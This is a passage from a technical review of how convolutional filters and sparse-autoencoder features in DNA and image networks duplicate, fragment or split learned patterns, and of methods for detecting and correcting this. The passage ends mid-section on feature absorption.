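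NeuronMotif examines one neuron at a time, so it does not remove duplicates across neurons. In Basset, one second-layer neuron detected repeats of AAC and another detected repeats of GTT, which are the same pattern on opposite strands. NeuronMotif also does not show whether a neuron raises or lowers the prediction. *Unveil cis-acting combinatorial mRNA motifs by interpreting deep neural network*, which applies NeuronMotif to messenger RNA, therefore adds a test of whether sequences that activate a neuron differ from those that do not in properties such as stability.

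### Motifs that recur across retrained networks

In another strategy, researchers still read filters, but they retrain the network many times from different random starting weights and keep only the patterns that recur. A pattern that depends on the starting weights should disappear in most other runs.

Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues did this with their 1,000 networks for pancreatic tissue. They kept 373 known motifs that the filters matched in more than 50 networks, at a false-discovery rate below 5%. Any one network would have given a very incomplete list, because each had only 29 matched filters on average. Even the most frequent motif, FOXA1's, appeared in only 838 networks, and CTCF's appeared in 833. The list included the motifs of all six proteins whose binding data the networks had trained on. It contains fewer than 373 distinct patterns, because some proteins, such as FOXA1,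 FOXA2 and FOXA3, have very similar motifs.

The threshold should exclude false matches that occur at random. If 5% of the matches were false, each network would have about 1.5 false matches, or about 1,450 in total. Spread at random over a database of 1,000 motifs, these would give each motif one or two false matches, far below the threshold of 50. But a fragment that most networks learn will match the same wrong motif each time, and that motif would easily pass the threshold.

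Sudarshan, Liao and Regev, in *Novel Insights into RNA Splicing from Interpretable Machine Learning*, went further and tested whether the recurring motifs were enough to make the predictions. Their network predicted how often cells would use one of two competing sites for splicing, the process of cutting and rejoining RNA. It had one layer of 24 filters followed by a weighted sum. They trained a copy on each of 30 bootstrap samples (random samples of the training data drawn with replacement), which gave 720 filters in total.

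They described each filter by its contribution to the prediction for every training sequence, so two filters with different weights but nearly the same effect count as similar. They discarded filters whose contributions correlated below 0.35 with those of every other filter, and grouped the rest into six clusters at a threshold of 0.9. From each cluster, they chose the filter whose responses to all possible short sequences best matched those of the other filters in the cluster.

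Finally, Sudarshan and colleagues fixed these six filters and retrained only the output weights. This retraining has a single best solution, so it doesn't divide output weight arbitrarily among duplicates. The root-mean-square prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.127 with 24 filters to 0.137 with six. All six motifs resembled those of known splicing proteins, and one, for SRSF3, had been missing from an earlier analysis of the same data. They found highly consistent motifs when they repeated the procedure on three other cell lines.

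Retraining also showed how unreliable a single network can be. Even strong motifs such as UAG were missing from many of the 30 runs, although prediction error barely varied.

A pattern that recurs across runs does not depend on one set of starting weights, but it may be only part of a motif, because a design that favours fragments will produce them in every run. Koo and Eddy's network without pooling produced fragments in all five runs. Recurrence also does not show that a protein binds there, since every retrained network can learn the same bias in the data. Refitting with six filters and repeating the experiment in other cells provide stronger evidence. Fragments that could not replace whole motifs would have made the predictions much worse, and a bias specific to one dataset would have been less likely to reappear in the others.

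### Current practice in large DNA models

Nagai and colleagues, who reviewed the field in February 2026, also conclude that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs without strong design constraints. For models that predict gene regulation, they describe a workflow that starts with attribution maps, which researchers cluster into motifs.

*Chromatin accessibility during human first-trimester neurodevelopment* is a typical application of attribution followed by TF-MoDISco. Its network had four convolutional layers and distinguished types of developing nerve cell by their accessible DNA. The procedure found an average of six seqlets per accessible region, and at least one in 84% of the selected regions. The biotechnology company Genentech teaches the same procedure to users of its Decima software in *Detecting and Clustering Seqlets with Modisco*.

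A motif found this way may still belong to a different protein from the one under study. *Learning In-Silico Maps of Transcription Factor Binding and Cooperativity interactions* finds that current models often predict a protein's binding from a broad set of other motifs that tend to occur nearby. The network does use these motifs to make its predictions, but they don't describe what the protein itself binds to.

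Researchers therefore often follow attribution with virtual experiments. They can remove a motif from a sequence to test whether the prediction depends on it, or insert it into many random sequences to test whether it is enough by itself. Averaging over the random sequences reduces the influence of the rest of each sequence. These tests measure cause and effect within the model, but as Nagai and colleagues warn, they can mislead if the altered sequences are too unlike the training data for the model to make good predictions.

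Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues combined both ideas in SEAM, a method introduced in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*. SEAM usually makes 100,000 variants of one sequence, each with about 10% of its letters mutated, and computes an attribution map for every variant. It then clusters entire maps of the same place in the genome, which preserves the arrangement of all the motifs there, whereas TF-MoDISco clusters short pieces from many places. In one fruit fly sequence, SEAM found a single mutation that, in the model's predictions, turned an activating AP-1 site into a site for the repressor TTK. It also separated the motifs from a diffuse background signal that mutations hardly changed. At one human promoter, this background followed the share of G and C, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer.

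### Sparse autoencoders on DNA models

Some of the largest DNA models are genomic language models, which learn by predicting letters of DNA from surrounding or preceding letters. They do not directly predict binding, so researchers have begun to look for motifs in their internal activations using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large learned dictionary. If a model spreads a motif over many neurons, a single feature could in principle represent that combination of neurons.

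The method also works on convolutional layers. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies it to the early layers of Borzoi, a large model that predicts gene activity, and reports hundreds of features that match known binding motifs. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, features from the language model Evo 2 were easier to interpret than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on genomic annotations. *Decode-gLM* found a feature for a viral enhancer in a model whose training data supposedly excluded viruses, and traced the feature to contaminated reference databases.

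Matching a feature to a known motif has the same weakness as matching a filter. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, found that simple comparisons with PWMs produced hundreds of false matches, because features that responded to repeats or GC content looked like motif detectors. Ali corrected for this by comparing sequences of similar composition, then removed individual features while the model was running and measured how its predictions changed. Across three proteins and two models, 7 to 14 of the 15 features tested passed in each case. Removing randomly chosen features had no detectable effect.

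*Hidden State Genomics* trained sparse autoencoders on all 24 layers of another DNA language model. It similarly found that feature labels based on correlation with known annotations were inconsistent from layer to layer and could not establish what a feature does.

Sparse autoencoders can also fragment motifs. Nagai and colleagues report that individual features often capture only part of a biological signal or merge several signals. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) describes features in HyenaDNA, a small model, that were usually right when they marked a binding site, but some missed many of the other sites for the same protein. Several features that each covered some variants of a motif would produce this pattern, but so would a single incomplete feature.

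## Do image networks split and copy features too?

Image networks also contain similar filters and spread concepts over several of them, but it is harder to tell when this is a fault. In DNA, researchers can plant a motif and check whether a filter recovers it. Photographs have no comparable set of true patterns to check filters against. A dog, for example, can appear at any size, from any angle and in many colours, so no single pattern matches the label "dog".

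Researchers also expect the first layer to do different things in image and DNA networks. In image networks it typically detects edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into textures, parts and objects. A first-layer filter that responds to the edge of a dog's ear is therefore working as expected, whereas one in a DNA network that holds half of the CTCF motif may be a fragment.

### Overlapping filters in a very small network

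Networks with more filters than patterns tend to learn duplicates, but filters can also be redundant in a network too small for its task. Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018), in *RePr*, examined a network with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, which sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Its accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 93.5% for VGG-16, a much larger network. Many of its filters still had strongly correlated activations, especially in the second layer. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to training, since a network that fits its data so poorly has no spare capacity.

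They also removed one filter at a time, and most second-layer filters contributed less than one percentage point of accuracy each. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so if 32 filters shared the remaining 48 points equally, each would contribute only 1.5 points even with no redundancy.

To measure overlap directly, Prakash and colleagues write out each filter's weights as one long list and scale it to length 1. If $\hat w_i$ is the scaled list for filter *i* in a layer of *J* filters, its overlap with the rest of the layer is

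$$O_i=\frac1J\sum_{j\ne i}\big|\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j\big|$$

Each term is 1 for an unshifted copy, even a weaker one because of the scaling, and 0 for two filters at right angles. The overlap can be much lower if the copy is shifted. For example, if two filters hold the invented DNA motif TTGCATCC but one holds it one column further along, the overlap is only 0.25, because only two of the eight letters line up. If one filter holds TTGC in its first four columns and another holds ATCC in its last four, the overlap is zero, so the measure cannot find this kind of split.

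RePr uses the measure to restart filters during training:

1. Train the whole network for 20 passes through the data.
2. Remove the 30% of filters with the highest overlap.
3. Train the remaining filters for 10 passes.
4. Put the removed filters back with new starting weights, at right angles to their old weights and to the filters that stayed.

Prakash and colleagues repeat this cycle three times.

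| Network | Dataset | Error with standard training | Error with RePr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 32 filters | CIFAR-10 | 27.9% | 23.6% |
| Three layers of 32 filters | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23.7% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 21.5% | 20.7% |

The plain networks gained most. ResNet and DenseNet, which have connections that skip over layers, gained less, and the largest DenseNet became slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Since RePr leaves each network's design unchanged, the gains suggest that standard training uses filters inefficiently. RePr also partly resembles sequential training, because a restarted filter begins learning when the others already explain much of the label, although all the filters then train together again.

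Overlap itself may not have been the problem. When Prakash and colleagues added an overlap penalty to the loss, the three-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 72.1% to 72.8%, compared with 76.4% for RePr. Restarting filters chosen by other criteria also helped, so part of RePr's gain probably comes from retraining weak filters. Knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one's output probabilities, raised accuracy to 74.8% even though it made the filters overlap more.

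### How many filters does a concept need?

A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts to recognise, so some concepts must share filters. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested how much concepts share filters in AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used Broden, a separate collection of over 60,000 images with labels for colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For 682 concepts, the labels mark which pixels belong to the concept.

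Fong and Vedaldi tried to reproduce those marks in two ways, without changing AlexNet. In the first, they took the single filter that worked best on training images and marked every place where its activation was in its own top 0.5%. In the second, they learned a weight for every filter in the layer. At each place, they added up the weights of the filters whose activations were in their own top 0.5%, and marked the place if the total was positive. They scored each method on held-out images by dividing the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true area by the number in either.

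In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, it did so for 75.7%. Most of the concepts for which it did worse had few examples or involved very small objects. The size of the advantage is more informative than these percentages, because a combination can always put all its weight on one filter, so with enough data it should rarely do worse. On average, combinations scored about two to four times as high as single filters in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels.

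The number of filters needed depended on the concept. In the fifth layer, scores stopped improving at about eight filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding only whether an image contained the concept took about 50 filters for most categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the 16-filter version as a baseline.

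These results show that one filter is rarely enough to recognise a concept, but they don't show that training has split a feature. Sixteen filters for "dog" could include separate detectors for ears, fur and legs, which is how an image network should recognise an object. They could also include separate detectors for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, or filters with negative weights that rule out cats. Human labels don't identify which of these is a single true pattern, so Net2Vec cannot count fragments as the planted-motif experiments did.

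Fong and Vedaldi also found the reverse problem, in which one filter serves several concepts. About 15% of first-layer filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. One fifth-layer filter appeared to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows alike.

The best filter for a concept such as "dog" or "train" marked no correct pixels in many of the images containing that concept, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Researchers who look only at the images that activate a filter most would miss these failures, just as a DNA logo leaves out every site below its cut-off.

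### Do two networks learn the same filters?

If each filter held one natural feature of images, separately trained networks should learn roughly the same filters. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Li and colleagues then compared filters by correlating their activations on the same images.

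Some filters had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but many did not. In the first layer, 17% of one network's filters had no counterpart correlated above 0.5 in the other network. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

One possible reason is that networks use different numbers of filters for the same group of features. Li and colleagues give the example of one network with six filters for faces and another with five. If every filter must have its own partner, one of the six is left over. Li and colleagues found that matches often became much worse under this requirement, which fits their explanation but does not prove it.

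They next predicted each filter in one network from a weighted sum of filters in the other, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of filters small. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 filters gave a prediction error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 filters gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. The error was about 0.5 when the penalty was so strong that it should have removed nearly all the weights. Predictions were poor in the later layers even without a penalty, so we can learn little about those layers from this method.

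Li and colleagues conclude that the first two layers store some features in single filters and others across small groups of filters. The groups cover the same features in each network but divide them differently. Fragments would produce this result, since two networks could cut the same pattern in different places, but complete detectors with different settings would produce it too. For example, if one network has edge detectors at 0° and 30° and another has one at 15°, the sum of the first two will predict the third quite well, although none is a fragment.

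Giving two networks more filters does not seem to make their filters match better. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared pairs of networks at different widths, up to 32 times the usual number of filters. The average correlation between the best one-to-one matches stayed almost constant as width increased.

Individual filters are still meaningful. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues took a trained network and replaced each layer's outputs, before the activation function, with random mixtures of them. They froze the mixed layers and retrained the rest. The mixing lost no information, but accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had never learned anything. Several sets of filters can work equally well, but an arbitrary mixture of a good set can't replace it.

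### Families of similar filters

A network may need many similar filters because the same thing appears in many forms. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of such filters in InceptionV1, another network trained on ImageNet. One family contains ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. Others detect lines at different angles, circles of different sizes, or one colour surrounded by its opposite. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs become common, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

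Image networks can learn a family of filters that detect the same feature at different orientations. Rotating the image moves the activity from one filter in the family to the next, so it has nearly the same effect as swapping the filters. This property is called equivariance. A filter for a DNA motif and a filter for its reverse complement form a similar pair.

The connections between layers show that the network uses the differences in orientation between curve detectors. Each late curve detector receives positive weights from early detectors for the same orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite orientation. Other filters combine curves of several orientations into a circle, which a network with ten copies of one curve detector could not do.

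To check that these families weren't just an interpretation of one network, Olah and colleagues trained a model in which half the filters had to come in 16 rotated versions. It learned similar families for curves, object boundaries and fur. The model was very inaccurate because they had not tuned it, but it produced the features they expected.

The design of a network also determines which variants it has to learn. A fully connected network trained on images learns many copies of the same edge detector at different positions. A convolutional network slides one filter over the whole image, so it has little need for those copies, but it still has to learn a separate filter for each angle.

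### Telling a variant from a duplicate

Similar weights are not enough to identify a duplicate. Consider a simple edge detector that compares the brightness on its two sides. For an edge of fixed strength in direction *φ*, a detector tuned to direction *θ* gives the output

$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(\varphi-\theta)\big)$$

Two such detectors tuned 30° apart have weights that overlap by cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so RePr's measure would treat them as close to copies. Their outputs differ in an important way:

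| Direction of the edge | Detector at 0° | Detector at 30° | Half-strength copy of the detector at 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The half-strength copy's output is always half of the original's. The 30° detector's output is not a fixed multiple of the first detector's, because it responds to a 90° edge and the first detector does not. If all directions are equally common, the two outputs have a correlation of 0.80, and 36% of the variation in the second is unexplained by the first. The 30° detector is therefore a variant, though a researcher who looked only at edges near 0° might mistake it for a copy.

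This suggests a test for any two similar filters, A and B:

1. Take images that strongly activate A, then rotate, flip, resize and recolour them. Duplicates respond most strongly to the same versions, while variants prefer different ones. Olah and colleagues describe this check for curve detectors.
2. Compare the two outputs on a wide range of ordinary images, allowing for a small shift. If B is a duplicate, its output is close to a constant multiple *c* of A's output everywhere.
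3. Delete B, add *c* times its outgoing weights to those of A, and measure the predictions again, including on the images that activated B most.

The last step changes nothing if B is an exact duplicate of A. For a near-copy, the size of the change shows how much the difference between A and B matters. The change would be large for the pairs described earlier with huge, opposite output weights. Deleting B without adjusting A would be a worse test, since even an exact duplicate contributes part of the total.

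### Many filters with the same few shapes

Many newer image networks use depthwise convolution, which produces repetition on a much larger scale. An ordinary filter reads all the channels (the outputs of individual filters) from the previous layer, while a depthwise filter reads only one. A separate step, pointwise convolution, then mixes the channels at each position. For *C* channels and filters *k* pixels wide, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) gives $k^2C^2$ weights for the ordinary layer and $k^2C+C^2$ for the separated one. With 100 channels and 7×7 filters, this is 490,000 weights against 14,900.

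Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million 5×5 depthwise filters and over a million 7×7 ones from many trained networks. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter with a single number. The filters fell into about ten groups. Some had a bright centre and a dark surround or the reverse, some were crosses, and others resembled edge detectors. More than 95% of filters fitted one of these groups in two small versions of the network ConvNeXt, compared with 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer. Ordinary convolutional filters showed no such regularity beyond the first layer.

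To test how much these shapes matter, the group split ImageNet into man-made and natural objects (*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, 2024). A network trained on natural objects reached 86.9% accuracy both when it learned its own depthwise filters and when it used frozen ones copied from a network trained on man-made objects. Accuracy was 86.2% when the copied filters were also shuffled between layers.

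In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the group started with 50 candidate shapes and repeatedly removed the one that mattered least. Accuracy held up until only about eight remained. They then replaced all 49,632 depthwise filters in the largest ConvNeXt V2 with scaled copies of eight shapes, each with a constant added. Without retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. Eight random shapes reduced it to 0.09%. A smaller ConvNeXt V2 that kept the eight shapes fixed throughout training reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training.

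Yet these filters are not duplicates by the test above, because two depthwise filters with identical weights are applied to different channels. One might sharpen the output of a fur detector and the other the output of a wheel detector, and deleting either would lose information. The experiments reduced the number of different *shapes*, but not the number of filters. They also show that a depthwise filter's weights can reveal little about its role. If eight fixed shapes are enough, trained networks must differ mostly in how they mix the channels.

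Other recent work looks for redundancy in the filters' outputs. *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes an image reconstruction network in which many filters highlighted similar features or nothing meaningful, and concludes that many weights could be removed without harming the results. *HASTE* (2026) compresses trained image networks by comparing channels separately in each patch of the input. Where several channels have nearly proportional values, it merges them, along with the filter weights applied to them. Two channels can therefore be merged in a patch of plain sky but kept separate in a patch of fur.

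## What can be read in an image network instead of single filters?

A single filter in an image network rarely represents one concept. Researchers have tried to get around this by changing how filters are trained, dividing filters that mix patterns, or learning new units that each combine many filters. The new units are often easier for people to interpret than single filters. But they are also learned jointly, and they can split and overlap much as filters do.

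### Training filters in groups

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) divides the filters in each layer into groups of equal size before training. An extra loss pushes the filters in a group to respond in the same parts of each image. The researcher interprets each group as a unit, so similar filters within it are intended.

If two filters respond in regions *A* and *B* of an image, the loss is a smooth version of

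$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, if one filter responds at six positions, the other at four, and they share two of these, the loss is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Two copies of a filter have a loss of zero, even if one is weaker, because the method first rescales each filter's responses.

How the loss affects fragments depends on their position in the filter. Suppose one filter holds the TTGC of the invented DNA motif TTGCATCC in its first four columns, and another holds ATCC in its last four. Both respond at the same position wherever the full motif occurs, so the loss hardly changes them, but someone who reads the whole group will see both halves. If both fragments are in the first four columns, the filters respond four positions apart, and the loss pushes them to change.

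Varshneya and colleagues add two more terms. One keeps each filter's responses close together in the image. The other replaces ordinary weight decay with a block penalty, the sum of each group's weight size (the square root of its summed squared weights). They intend it to favour a few strong groups and to stop several groups from learning the same concept, such as "car". But if different groups hold the pieces or copies of TTGCATCC, this penalty gives the same totals as weight decay did in the earlier comparison, so it discourages fragments but not half-strength copies.

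They tested the method on synthetic images that each contained two figures. Each figure was a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green, which gives 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. When the label recorded only whether the image contained a square, the second layer had filters for 10 of the 15 concepts with ordinary weight decay and 14 with all three new terms. When the labels instead distinguished every combination of shapes and colours, the network learned the concepts well with or without the new terms. Lee and Koo's networks similarly failed to learn planted motifs that the label did not require.

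For real photographs, Varshneya and colleagues counted the different concepts from the Broden collection that matched at least one filter in each layer, then added the counts across layers. A second filter for the same concept does not raise a layer's count.

| Network | Training data | Standard training | Block penalty only | All three terms | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places365 (scenes) | 130 | 173 | 185 | 51.1% to 50.5% |
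| AlexNet | ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | 56.3% to 55.1% |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 315 | not given | 332 | 54.9% to 54.9% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 259 | not given | 266 | 71.8% to 70.6% |

The only large gain was for AlexNet on Places365, and the block penalty alone produced 43 of the 55 additional matches. Making filters in a group respond together therefore added little. Accuracy fell only slightly, though the drop on ImageNet was a little more than the one percentage point that Varshneya and colleagues give as the upper limit. The counts describe single filters, so they don't show whether each group represents one concept.

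### Pushing filters apart

Orthogonality penalties do the opposite and make filters as different as possible. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018) tested several of them on general image networks, after earlier work had used them mostly in specialised models. The common version writes each filter's weights as one row of a table *K* and penalises

$$\lVert KK^\top-I\rVert$$

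This is zero if every filter has length 1 and any two filters are at right angles.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that this condition is too weak for filters that slide, because it compares them only in the same position. Their version also compares each filter with shifted copies of the others and of itself. The difference is clear with TTGCATCC, if we scale each filter to length 1 and make it wide enough to hold a shifted copy:

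| Two filters | Overlap in the same position | Largest overlap at any shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies, one shifted by a column | 0.25 | 1 |
| TTGC in columns 1–4 and ATCC in columns 5–8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both penalties discourage exact copies, but only the sliding version fully detects the shifted copy. The common version does not penalise the two half-motif filters, but it does penalise a whole-motif filter paired with an empty one, because the empty filter has length 0 instead of 1. It therefore favours fragments when there is nothing else to learn.

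The sliding version penalises the halves, but only because two letters happen to match when ATCC slides over TTGC. It also penalises the complete motif, because two of its eight letters match when it is shifted one column against itself. So neither penalty is designed to detect a split pattern.

Orthogonality improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet reached 75.3% with standard training, 76.5% with the common penalty and 78.1% with the sliding penalty. The gain on ImageNet was about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues also found that filters in a standard ResNet became more similar in deeper layers, and that their sliding penalty reduced this similarity the most. They did not test whether people could interpret the filters more easily. Prakash and colleagues, who restarted overlapping filters during training, argue that penalising similar weights is not enough to make features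 cover the full range of inputs.

For images, strict orthogonality could also remove useful variants. A simple edge detector at any angle is a weighted sum of a horizontal one and a vertical one, so at most two such detectors can be orthogonal to each other, and a family of ten orientations would break the rule. *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs* (2023) reports that a relaxed penalty works better than a strict one in larger networks. Lost variants could be one reason, but the paper's explanation is a more general conflict between strict orthogonality and the model's capacity.

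### Dividing a filter that mixes patterns

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) divide a polysemantic neuron (here, one filter's output) according to what activates it, leaving the network unchanged. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each image, they calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed, using gradient × input with that layer's activations as the input. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of a fur detector and a detector for maze-like lines. A dog and a maze might both give it an activation of 5, but the contributions would be (5, 0) for the dog and (0, 5) for the maze. PURE clusters the images by these contributions and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron.

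Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer before the classifier in three ResNets. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to both lipstick and wild boar, and PURE separated the two. They measured the separation by cropping each image to the relevant part and comparing the crops using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. PURE's clusters were more distinct than those from an earlier method, which clusters images by all the activations in the neuron's own layer. That method can group images by irrelevant content. For instance, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations differed between its images because some also contained aeroplanes or boats.

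Dividing neurons by clustering clearly helped for only a few hundred of the 2,048 in that layer of ResNet-50. This estimate depends on CLIP, which can wrongly split one abstract pattern into two. For one neuron, it separated dogs from toy windmills, although the neuron seemed to respond to the triangular shapes in both.

PURE always produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, so it can split even a neuron that has only one pattern. Because it works on one neuron at a time, it can't merge duplicates or join fragments in different neurons.

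### Learning units from many filters

A sparse autoencoder can do both in principle. At each position in an image, it approximates the layer's activations *x* as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where *b* is a constant, $d_i$ is a direction that can involve many filters, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature *i*. Training keeps most of these strengths at zero. If two half-strength copies of a filter always respond together, with activations such as (4, 4), one feature with equal weight on both can represent them. The same is true of two fragments that respond together.

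Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues described ten curve detectors. Those detectors left gaps at some orientations. Some of the autoencoder features matched the known detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. Gorton confirmed this by measuring the features' responses to artificial curves of many orientations and sizes.

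The method also divided mixed neurons, such as one that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented this neuron mainly with three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps features sparse, the mixed feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, so the mixed feature was probably an artifact of the autoencoder.

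Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't measure how often the method succeeds. The main experiments also covered only part of some layers. InceptionV1 divides many of its layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, but later tests showed that many were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the branch that contains the curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features spread across several layers. An autoencoder trained on one layer would capture only part of such a feature.

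### Grouping filters by their effect

Like a filter's logo, a feature built from activations does not show whether the network uses the response. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, which addresses this by training a sparse autoencoder on contributions, which measure how much each filter changes the output.

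For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, CODEC calculates every filter's contribution to the score of the network's top-ranked class. It uses Integrated Gradients, an attribution method whose contributions add up to the output they explain, which helps when filters are duplicated. In the earlier example, blocking one of seven copies of a filter barely changed the predicted probability, but Integrated Gradients would give each copy a contribution of 1 to the score, for the correct total of 7. CODEC then uses the autoencoder to look for modes, which are groups of filters that tend to contribute together.

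In ResNet-50, the modes explained an average of 85% of the variation in contributions. Melander and colleagues trained the autoencoder without class labels, yet its modes correlated with particular classes better than single filters or modes learned from activations did. They then disabled the 2% of filters that mattered most in the two modes most closely related to black widow spiders. The network became much worse at recognising black widows but remained about as good at other classes. Across many classes, removing a class with CODEC required disabling fewer filters than with the activation-based version.

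This is stronger evidence than a set of clear pictures because it tests what the network does without those filters. But the analysis of modes used only positive contributions, so it left out filters that help by lowering a score. Melander and colleagues also chose the modes by their correlation with a class, so the test doesn't show that every mode has a clear role.

### Do the new units split as well?

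Sparse autoencoders are trained by adjusting all their features together to reduce one shared reconstruction error, so they could have the same faults as jointly trained filters. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, a feature for dogs might become separate features for terriers, hounds and poodles. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a set of features that hardly overlap and together cover the cases of the original.

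When Melander and colleagues enlarged CODEC's dictionary, more modes correlated with image classes, but the sum of the modes for a class correlated with it no better than before. They concluded that the extra modes were redundant. They also report that retraining from different random starting weights gave nearly identical results, but this comparison used the summed modes for each class. Two runs could therefore divide a class among modes differently and still give matching results.

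In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders four times on DINOv2, a large vision model, changing only the random starting weights. They matched individual features between two runs as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A standard type of autoencoder scored 0.54. Fel and colleagues roughly interpret this as half the features staying the same and half being new, but the average would also be about 0.54 if every feature changed moderately.

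Their remedy requires each feature to be close to a weighted average of real activations. This raised the similarity to 0.93 and barely changed reconstruction quality. Part of the gain may come from the starting point. Their published code starts each feature at one of a fixed set of typical activations, so runs that share this set begin with the same dictionary.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, much like the experiments with planted motifs. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, from sets of 9 to 20. They passed the collages through a vision model and trained an autoencoder with exactly one feature per object. For each object, they found the feature that best indicated whether it was present. With ResNet-50, these features were right 81.5% of the time for the standard autoencoder and 96.0% for the improved one. The first figure is less impressive than it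 looks, because each object is absent from most collages. If the collages draw equally on a set of 20 objects, a feature that never responds is right 80% of the time. With nine objects, it is right 56% of the time.

Dictionary size affects which features an autoencoder finds, and the most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would reach a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2, a small language model. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved it, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

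The features in larger dictionaries were often combinations of other features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, and its dictionary of 2,304 features explained 55% of their variation. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose each image contains one shape in one colour, with three options for each. Six features, one for each shape and colour, can describe every image, but two must be active each time. With nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one must be active. Varshneya and colleagues counted such combinations as single concepts, whereas Leask and colleagues would divide them into a colour and a shape. There may be no single correct list of features, and Leask and colleagues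 recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Features with holes

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. It occurs when a general feature stops responding to some of its own cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. Suppose a network represents any dog by a direction $w_1$ and adds a second direction $w_2$ if the dog is a poodle. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. Two dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

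| Dictionary | Active features for a terrier | Active features for a poodle | Total strength for a poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | "dog" (1) | "dog" (1) and "poodle" (1) | 2 |
| $w_1$ and $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ | "dog" (1) | "poodle" (1.41) | 1.41 |

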